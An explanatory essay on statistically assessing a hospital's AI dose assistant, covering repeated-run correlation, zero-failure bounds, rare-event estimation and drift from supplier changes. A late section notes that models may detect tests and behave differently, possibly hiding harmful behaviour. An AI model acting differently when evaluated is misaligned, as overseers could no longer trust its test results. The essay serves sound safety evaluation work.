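In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making deterministic output the default. They say a single deterministic run hides dangerous outputs that appear only when testers sample many times and vary the wording. That is a good reason not to test a system at temperature zero if it will run at 0.7. It is a weaker reason to keep randomness in a dose assistant, because a repeatable error is easier to investigate. The hospital should test at the settings it will use, because temperature can also change accuracy. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that one programming model solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero.

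### How much answers vary at temperature zero

Published measurements of how often a task's result changes between runs differ widely. The lowest rates come from *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which ran three models ten times on each of 150 tasks that required a correctly formed request to a software tool. For the three models, 0.7%, 2.0% and 2.7% of tasks passed on some runs and failed on others.

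Programming agents, which take many steps, each building on the last, vary more. In the web-development benchmark *WatchPoint* (2026), two runs of one model under identical conditions gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). A second model's results differed on 12.7%. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and every configuration's score varied at least as much as it had with random sampling.

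The length of the work probably explains much of the gap. A long program has many more points where two continuations are nearly tied than a short tool request does. The dose assistant's brief answers are more like the tool requests, but if its model reasons at length before answering, it may behave more like the programming agents. The hospital cannot use a figure measured on another model either. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, the standard deviation between repeated scores ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3, with each model at its usual settings.

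An average score can also stay steady while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Chen and colleagues reworded their tasks in four ways that kept the meaning, such as adding a general instruction to use the tools. One model's average stayed between 80% and 82%, but it passed different tasks under different wordings. By their measure of task-by-task change, rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning. This gives the hospital another reason to vary the phrasing between repeat runs.

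### What repeated runs are worth

If rerunning a question almost never changes the result, the reruns provide almost no new evidence about other questions. To calculate how much they provide, the team has to separate two kinds of variation. Questions differ in q, and runs of one question differ by chance. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the combined effect. For n questions drawn at random from the operational profile, with m runs each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

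B/n + W/(n × m)

where B is the variance of q between questions and W is the average of q(1 − q), the variance between runs of one question. Extra runs shrink only the second term, whereas extra questions shrink both. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as independent gave 2.5.

The correlation between runs, ρ (rho), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions:

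ρ = B / (B + W)

ρ is also the correlation between the results of two runs of the same question. Assistant A, whose errors all fall on the same questions, has a ρ of 1, and assistant B, which is equally likely to err on any question, has a ρ of 0.

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several members of one household. Their correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 1965 book by Kish, is the design effect:

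design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. With ten runs and a ρ of 1, the design effect is 10, so the ten answers are only as informative as one. If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of answers.

Measured correlations are often high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning problems were right, ten times per answer at a temperature of 0.7. On the main set of problems, the correlation ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The researchers then estimated how often the models accepted wrong answers, using a method that assumed the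 judgments were independent. None of the method's 42 supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people and firms models mention, found a lower ρ of 0.258 across 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. Because ρ varies, the hospital has to measure it on its own assistant.

### The hospital's estimate

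The 0.1% rate of dangerous answers used so far was an assumption made to show the arithmetic. To measure the actual rate, the hospital draws 500 questions at random from its log, puts each to the assistant ten times in fresh sessions, and has the pharmacists judge all 5,000 answers. They find 60 that are dangerously wrong, a rate of 1.2%.

If the 5,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.012 × 0.988 / 5,000), or 0.15 percentage points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 1.2% estimate, would run from about 0.9% to 1.5%.

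The errors are far from independent. Three questions failed on all ten runs, ten questions failed on three runs each, and the other 487 never failed. To estimate ρ, the team looks at pairs of runs of the same question. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 in all. Both runs failed in 165 of them (3 × 45 + 10 × 3), or 0.73%. Independent runs would both fail in 0.012², or 0.014%. The correlation is the excess divided by the variance of a single result:

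ρ = (0.00733 − 0.00014) / (0.012 × 0.988) ≈ 0.6

The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and the effective sample is 5,000 / 6.4, or about 780 answers. The interval widens to about 0.4% to 2.0%. At 200,000 questions a year, this corresponds to roughly 900 to 3,900 dangerous answers, compared with 1,800 to 3,000 for the narrow interval.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cautions that putting an effective sample size into a formula meant for independent trials gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation. The hospital can check its interval more simply by treating each question's share of failures (1.0, 0.3 or 0) as a single observation. The standard error of those 500 numbers gives the same interval to one decimal place. Both calculations still depend on the 13 questions that failed at least once, and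 three of those account for half the errors. If the random draw had missed these three, the estimate would have been about 0.6%.

The table shows what other test designs would achieve if the error rate and ρ stayed the same.

| Questions × runs | Answers to judge | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.2% to 2.2% |
| 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 781 | 0.4% to 2.0% |
| 500 × 20 | 10,000 | 806 | 0.4% to 2.0% |
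| 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 | 1,471 | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.9% to 1.5% |

Nine extra runs of every question narrowed the interval only slightly and gave the pharmacists 4,500 more answers to judge. Another ten runs would barely narrow it further, because the effective sample for 500 questions cannot exceed 500/ρ, or 833, however many runs the team adds. Asking 5,000 different questions once each would have produced the same number of answers and an interval about 60% narrower.

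A few repeats may still be worthwhile, because the pharmacists have to work out the correct dose only once per question and can then judge further answers quickly. If preparing a question takes c times as long as judging one answer, the most efficient number of runs per question is √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ). With a ρ of 0.6 and a c of 6, that is two runs. Without repeats, the team could not have told the three questions that always fail from the ten that fail occasionally.

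The extra questions also have to differ from one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial equipment maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each rule. Results on questions from the same rule correlated at about 0.9, so the whole set gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. The hospital could have the same problem if it reached its target number of questions by asking about the same antibiotic at 45 body weights.

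A shortage of questions most affects failure-rate estimates for small groups of patients. A random sample of 500 questions contains about five on newborns. Running each of these ten times gives 50 answers, but with the same ρ they provide only as much information as about eight independent answers.

Anyone who publishes such a result should give the number of questions, the number of runs and the count of failures in the same unit. Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. Readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive individual responses.

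### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers who run a task several times often summarise the results in one of two ways. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success chance s on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

If a system has a 70% chance of success on each independent try (s = 0.7), the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 99.8%, and the chance that all five succeed is 17%. The gap between these two measures widens as the number of tries, k, grows, so a score means little unless its author states k.

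Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how consistently models completed 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or paying a refund, with 20 tries at each. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of tasks on an average try and 47.5% on all 20. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% on an average try, 89.4% at least once and 10.9% on all 20. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests models on questions about patient records, an older Qwen model answered 20.5% of questions correctly at least once in four runs and 5.2% in all four. Those runs mixed two temperatures, so the figures do not describe a single setting.

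At-least-once success is a suitable measure when someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest, as a programmer can by running tests. A nurse gets one answer and usually asked because she did not know the dose, so it does not help her that another run would have been right. For a safety claim about the assistant, the hospital needs the failure rate per answer, which determines how many dangerous answers to expect, and every-time success, which indicates how many questions staff can ask repeatedly without getting a dangerous answer.

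Every-time success has to be calculated question by question. Raising the hospital's average success rate of 98.8% to the tenth power gives 88.6%, but 487 of the 500 test questions, or 97.4%, had no dangerous answer in ten runs. The true figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in a few questions. For a k smaller than the number of runs m, Milletarì and Kundu divide the number of ways to choose k of the c successes by the number of ways to choose k of the m runs. A question with seven successes in ten runs scores 21/45, or 47%, for k = 2. Squaring 0.7 gives 49%, and estimates made that way are on average slightly too high.

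Ten successes do not prove that a question is safe, since a test without failures only limits how high the failure rate can be. Of the 13 questions that did fail, a majority vote over several runs would probably correct the ten that failed occasionally but not the three that failed every time, which need a different remedy.

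## Bounding failures too rare to appear in tests

None of the 60 dangerous answers in the hospital's test was a tenfold overdose, the error most likely to kill a patient. The assistant might still recommend one, but the hospital can calculate how often it could do so without the error appearing in a test.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the assistant gives a tenfold overdose with probability p on a randomly drawn question. The chance that n independent questions produce none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would occur only 5% of the time:

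(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The hospital draws 3,000 new questions at random from its log, asks each one once and finds no tenfold overdose. The bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so at 200,000 questions a year there could still be up to 200 tenfold overdoses. To show that there are fewer than 2 a year, the hospital would need about 300,000 failure-free answers, or a year and a half of questions. If two pharmacists each spent two minutes on every answer, the checking would take 20,000 hours in total, more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

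The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An assistant that gave 20 tenfold overdoses a year would have a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-question test, and one that gave 2 a year would have a 97% chance, so a pass hardly helps the hospital tell them apart.

The formula also requires independent answers, so repeat runs of the same question may not count as separate answers. If the 3,000 answers came from ten runs of 300 questions, the bound could be as weak as 3/300, or 1%. The team cannot correct for this with a measured ρ, because a test without failures cannot show how failures cluster. The bound is also much weaker for small groups of patients. Only about 30 of the 3,000 questions concern newborns, so their bound is 9.5%, or 190 overdoses a year. Nearly all the overdoses that the overall bound allows could therefore happen to newborns.

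If a test does produce failures, the team can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, a method from 1934. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies it to harmful answers. At 95% confidence, the upper end of the interval is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer, and the lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. With no failures, the interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. This is higher than 3/n because the method splits the 5% between the two ends. A hospital that worries only about high rates can put all 5% at the upper end. A single tenfold overdose in 3,000 answers would then raise the bound from 200 a year to 316.

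### Why testing alone is not enough for very low rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot establish extremely low failure rates by testing alone. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate. If the rate changes during a flight, testers must estimate it at each stage, which takes even longer.

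Engineers can also repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell with each repair. The trend suggested that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average failure-free period that testers could claim for the system, and after 130 failures it was 70 times that period. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce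 a new fault, and only a long failure-free run of the repaired version gives confidence that it did not. The hospital therefore cannot delete a failure from its results just because the supplier has fixed the cause.

Neither paper rules out testing for less demanding targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but Daniels and Tudor point out that it also recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

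Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive requests slowly but can answer test requests quickly. If a system received one request a day and a test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to reach the one-in-a-billion level in 1.3 years. The dose assistant is a little like this, because staff ask it 548 questions a day and a computer could ask it 300,000 much faster than staff would. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli noted, and checking the answers is the slow step for the hospital.

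Engineers who need stronger claims can add other evidence, such as what they know about the design before testing. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the assistant never gives a tenfold overdose and a 50% chance that it gives one in every 1,000 answers. After 3,000 answers without such an overdose, the probability that it never gives one rises to 95%. If the second possibility were instead 2 overdoses a year, the same test would raise that probability only to 51%. Confidence in a very low rate then comes almost entirely from the prior evidence, which has to be good enough to support it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to establish the most extreme levels of reliability.

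Past safe operation can also count as testing. Ten hospitals of the same size using the same assistant would accumulate 300,000 answers in about eight weeks. Those answers support the 3/n bound only if staff would have noticed every tenfold overdose, the assistant's version stayed the same, and staff at the different hospitals ask similar questions.

A third possibility is to design the system so that assessing it takes less evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that a system's structure can determine the form of its unknown failure probability, so the assessor needs only simple arithmetic. For example, the hospital could add a small program that blocks any dose far above the formulary maximum. If at most 0.1% of the assistant's answers are tenfold overdoses, and the chance that the program has a fault that would let one through is at most 1%,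 then the chance that an answer is an overdose that gets through is at most 0.001%, or 2 a year. Engineers can inspect a short program far more thoroughly than a language model. The calculation holds only if the 1% is justified and the program receives the correct patient details.

### Importance sampling

When failures come from a model's randomness, testers can sometimes estimate a low rate with far fewer answers. In importance sampling, they draw answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration by weighting each failure:

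weight = probability of the answer under the real model / its probability under the altered model

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of answers drawn.

Suppose that, on one question, the assistant writes "1800" instead of "180" once in 10,000 runs, and an altered version does so once in 4 runs. Each overdose from the altered version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.25, or 0.0004. If 250 of its 1,000 answers are overdoses, the estimated overdose rate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or 0.0001, which matches the real assistant's rate. Running the real assistant 1,000 times would show no overdoses 90% of the time.

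Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured rare failures by brute force. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, which anyone can download, and an automated judge scored the answers. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
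|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures for 10,000 answers include every request that got at least one harmful answer, so they are not failure rates. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of being included. The figures show that most requests to Llama-3.1-8B carry some risk, often so small that a single answer rarely reveals it. The single answers came from a deterministic setting and the others from a temperature of 1, which may also explain some of the difference.

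Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling gave similar estimates to direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the saving was largest for the rarest behaviour. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. However, their comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, since there was nothing to compare. They also report much smaller probabilities, one of them 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 direct samples are too few to check.

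Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model makes different mistakes from the real one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure code. In its opening example, 2,000 runs typically showed no failure, which does not mean the failure rate is zero. Importance sampling worked well on short expressions that could fail in only one way. Longer functions could fail in several ways, and the altered model rarely produced some of these failures. One estimate was about a seventy-seventh of the direct count, and another was eleven times too high. An auditor would have no warning of such errors, because only the direct count reveals which kinds of failure are missing.

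The hospital's estimate could have the same problem. It will be far too low if the altered assistant mostly misplaces decimal points, while the real assistant's rare overdoses come from confusing two drugs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) combines samples from several altered distributions, which may cover more kinds of failure, but not necessarily all of them.

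Reichherzer and colleagues prefer to measure how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration, then extend that trend back to the unaltered model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. The worst were five times too high and about eight times too low. An estimate within a factor of three would still be useful to a hospital that wants to know whether to expect 2 overdoses a year or 200. But both approaches need the model's internal probabilities, which a hospital that rents its assistant usually cannot get.

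### Other ways to estimate rare failures

Weighted ensemble sampling draws only from the real model. The software generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it copies unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure and continues fewer of the others, adjusting the weights so that their total stays the same. Suppose one of 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, looks risky. The software continues it as ten copies, each with a weight of 0.001. If three copies end in an overdose, they add 0.003 to the estimated rate.

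*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is correct on average even if the software is poor at recognising risky answers, though a single estimate can still be far off. In a story-writing test with a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Its average estimate was 1.29 in 100,000, with a stated spread of 2.00. Versions that grouped unfinished answers poorly were less efficient than direct sampling.

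The method has a clearer advantage if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition, most versions of the method could reuse their old samples and still give estimates within about 2% of the reference rate, while the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low. This could help the hospital if it later decided to count fivefold overdoses as well.

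Testers who can see only a model's answers can estimate the rate of a rare failure in stages. Suppose 1% of answers give at least twice the correct dose, a tenth of those give at least five times, and a tenth of those at least ten times. Multiplying these shares gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 for overdoses of at least tenfold. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this principle to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. Its prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the paper warns against treating the results as frequencies in real use.

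Forecasting from extreme values instead estimates how risky the worst of many future questions will be. If a share F of questions has a failure probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new questions reaches that threshold is 1 − F^n. Suppose 999 in 1,000 questions have less than a 1% chance of a dangerous answer. A day with 548 questions then has a 42% chance of including at least one question with a 1% or greater chance of a dangerous answer. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, helps to estimate F when the threshold is near or beyond the highest failure probabilities in the sample.

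Angell and colleagues tested such forecasts on 7,725 reworded requests. Estimates from 30% of the requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. The requests were split at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both parts, which makes prediction easier than for new kinds of request. They also report that Jones and colleagues (2025) saved computation in earlier forecasts by using the probability of one fixed harmful text in place of the probability of all harmful answers.

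The best method also depends on which error would be worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that some methods return zero when they fail to find a rare event, while others tend to overestimate its probability. On small models, penalising underestimates more heavily reversed the ranking of two methods. If the true figure for the hospital is 2 overdoses a year, an estimate of zero would be worse than an estimate of 6.

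### Why a lower bound cannot clear a system

Nazeri and colleagues also developed a new guaranteed minimum for the failure rate. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text. If a search finds several different harmful answers to a request, the true rate of harmful answers must be at least the sum of their probabilities. If the judge has classified the answers correctly, this minimum is certain and needs no confidence level.

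In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B at a temperature of 1, the search generated 1,000 tokens and showed that the rate of harmful answers was at least about 4 in 10 million. Direct sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so its Clopper-Pearson interval ran from zero to 5.2%. The search rules out a rate of zero, but the upper bound on the true rate is still more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

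A lower bound can be enough to reject a system. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 2 tenfold overdoses a year, and staff ask the assistant 200,000 questions a year. One question makes up 1 in 10,000 of these, and a search finds answers to it that give tenfold overdoses and have a total probability of 20%. That question alone causes at least 200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.20 = 4 overdoses a year, so the hospital can reject the assistant without testing anything else.

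Now suppose the search finds overdoses that account for only 0.08 a year. The true figure may be 0.08, or it may be higher because the search missed some overdoses. Further searching can only raise this minimum, but the hospital needs an upper bound to show that the assistant is safe enough. To get one by adding up probabilities, it would have to list, for every question, harmless answers that covered almost 100% of the probability. There are too many possible wordings, even for short answers, to do this.

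### Imperfect judges, new questions and test awareness

All these calculations depend on the judge's accuracy. If an automated judge misses half of all tenfold overdoses, 3,000 answers with none flagged support a bound of 0.2%, twice the earlier figure. False alarms matter more when testers draw many answers to each request. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. These false alarms could inflate the figures that Angell and colleagues report for repeated sampling, and they list errors by automated judges among their limitations.

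A false alarm can do even more damage in importance sampling. In the earlier example, the correct answer "180" has a probability of 0.9999 under the real assistant and 0.75 under the altered one, so its weight is 1.33. If the judge wrongly flagged one such answer, it would count as much as 3,333 real overdoses and raise the estimate fourteenfold. The pharmacists should therefore personally check the failures with the largest weights. They should also check the answers behind a lower bound, since one mistake about a common answer could lead the hospital to reject a safe system.

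Even with a perfect judge, the results apply only to the questions tested and others like them. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest wording. The hospital's upper bound already allows for such variation if its log contains the wordings that staff use, but not for questions missing from the log. If a new drug accounts for 1 in 1,000 future questions and the assistant gives a tenfold overdose in 5% of those answers, it will cause 10 overdoses a year, even after 300,000 failure-free trials on older drugs.

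Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a recent model usually considered whether it was being evaluated. If that changes a model's answers, more trials will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Importance sampling does not help, because its weights correct for the altered model and not for the difference between a test and a ward. The effect may be small for arithmetic slips, but it could hide harmful behaviour that a model avoids only when it detects a test.

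The hospital can reduce this problem by using real questions in their original wording and format, or avoid it by having pharmacists judge answers that staff have already received. If the pharmacists check a random 3,000 of the roughly 16,700 answers from one month and find no tenfold overdose, the bound for that month is again about 0.1%, this time based on the assistant's behaviour in actual use.

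## Keeping the assessment valid when behaviour changes

The hospital's figure of 1.2% dangerous answers applies to the assistant as it was during the test. An update or a new mix of questions could later double the true rate while the assessment still contains the old figure.

### Causes of drift

Drift has five main causes. Repeating the original test would reveal some of them but not others.

| What changes | Invented example | Would the original test questions reveal it? |
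|---|---|---|
| The inputs | More questions concern newborns | No, because the test questions stay the same |
| The right answers | A safety notice halves a maximum dose | Only once pharmacists correct the answer key |
| The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | The supplier retrains the model | Yes, if the questions cover what got worse |
| The surrounding software | A new search program returns shorter extracts from the formulary | Yes, if the test runs through the same software as staff questions |
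| The use | Nurses stop checking answers on busy nights | No |

Engineers often call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the right answers "concept drift". A change in how people use the system may increase the harm without changing the error rate, because fewer people catch the errors.

Ordinary computer monitoring can miss all of these because it measures whether a system is running, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error message. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 publications, points out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality falls.

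Engineers can fit a smooth ageing curve to a thermostat because it wears mechanically. Most changes in an AI system's failure rate are better modelled as a series of steps, with a constant rate between each change and the next. If the model, the surrounding software, the questions, the right answers and the use all stay the same, the failure rate stays the same, however old the system is. When the supplier changes something, the rate can rise or fall suddenly.

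Suppose the assistant's error rate is 1.2% for ten months and 2.4% for the two months after an update. A straight line through the monthly rates predicts about 1.9% for the following month and a slow rise after that. The step model correctly predicts 2.4% until something else changes. It also gives the hospital a date to look up in the supplier's change log, whereas the line suggests gradual ageing with no particular cause. Smooth curves are still useful for tracking inputs and how staff use the assistant, since patient mix and staff habits can shift gradually.

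### Six faults at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two periods in which users received worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models caused the decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when changes to Anthropic's products caused it.

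| Period | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August to 4 September 2025 | Software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers to some requests |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A wrong server setting raised the probability of words that should rarely appear | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| 26 August to 12 September 2025 | New code for choosing words exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions | The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration |
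| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Faster answers, which users found less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short | Worse code |

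Each end date is the date of the main fix or the last reversal. The corrected routing did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until 16 September, and one outside platform still did not have it when Anthropic published its account.

Anthropic traced none of these faults to retraining. A hospital that recorded only the model's name would have had no sign that anything had changed.

The routing fault shows how hard a partial failure is to find. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of the model's requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so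 some people had a much worse experience than the averages suggest.

Suppose the dose assistant had such a fault, and the wrong servers gave dangerous answers to 25% of the questions they received. If 0.8% of all questions went to those servers, the overall rate of dangerous answers would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%, and pharmacists would need to check about 21,000 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% went there, the rate would rise to 5%, and checking about 90 answers would be enough.

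In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size and whether engineers had debugging tools on.

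The tests in 2026 failed for other reasons. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the staff who looked for it. The instruction to write briefly passed several weeks of testing, and Anthropic discovered the damage when one of a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. For reasoning effort, the tests did show slightly lower intelligence at the medium setting, but Anthropic accepted that in return for speed until users objected.

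Users reported problems in both periods, although Anthropic at first found their complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. The hospital should collect such reports but expect less from them, because a nurse may not notice a wrong dose the way a programmer notices code that does not run.

The 2026 faults did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. The 2025 faults could have affected a dose assistant built on the API, but the 2026 faults would not have. The assistant's own supplier could still make the same kinds of change to the instructions or the reasoning setting.

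### What suppliers disclose

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without corresponding public disclosure. Anthropic explained the lower reasoning effort in the product when it made the change, so that update was not silent. An undisclosed change to a safety filter would be silent even if the model's weights stayed the same.

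Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models on how well they disclose such changes. The mean score was 44.4% of the available points, and scores ranged from 21.6% for Meta to 62.9% for Cohere. All nine companies give their models dated or numbered names, but the model behind a name can change. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months.

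Most of the companies also publish safety evaluations, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one evaluated. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it had tested, although customers still could not check that the weights, instructions and filters in service were the same. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a different code.

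The scores measure how much companies disclose, not how often their systems change, so a company with a low score may still have a stable model. One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence for each score without rescoring them. Six of the nine companies in the study have contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. The hospital should therefore get written permission for its tests before it signs a contract.

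Evidence that hosted models change goes back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the 2023 study's best-known result, a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly. That measure counts code as a failure if extra text around it stops it from running, so the fall does not show that GPT-4 became five times worse at programming.

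Studies of changing model behaviour from 2026 vary in strength. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the tests. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the model, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the single new failure.

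In a third case, the investigator may have blamed the wrong cause. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o as a judge and measured how far strategies it had rewarded in one kind of task carried over to another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May and absent from all eight in June, under the same dated model name. Liu attributed the change to an unannounced update. But the requests went through an intermediary, and when Liu repeated the test through a different one on 27 June, the strong effect returned. A fault at the first intermediary would explain the results as well as an update by OpenAI would.

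### Repeating a fixed set of questions

A regression set is a fixed collection of questions that a team repeats after every update, or every night. The hospital can use the 500 questions from its original test. The pharmacists have already worked out the correct doses, so a simple program can check most of the new answers.

The hospital first needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same version. In the original test, three questions failed on every run and ten others failed on about 30% of runs. So about six questions will fail on any night, and about four will have a different result from the night before, two newly failing and two newly passing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported a similar check, in which the same version gave different answers on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeats.

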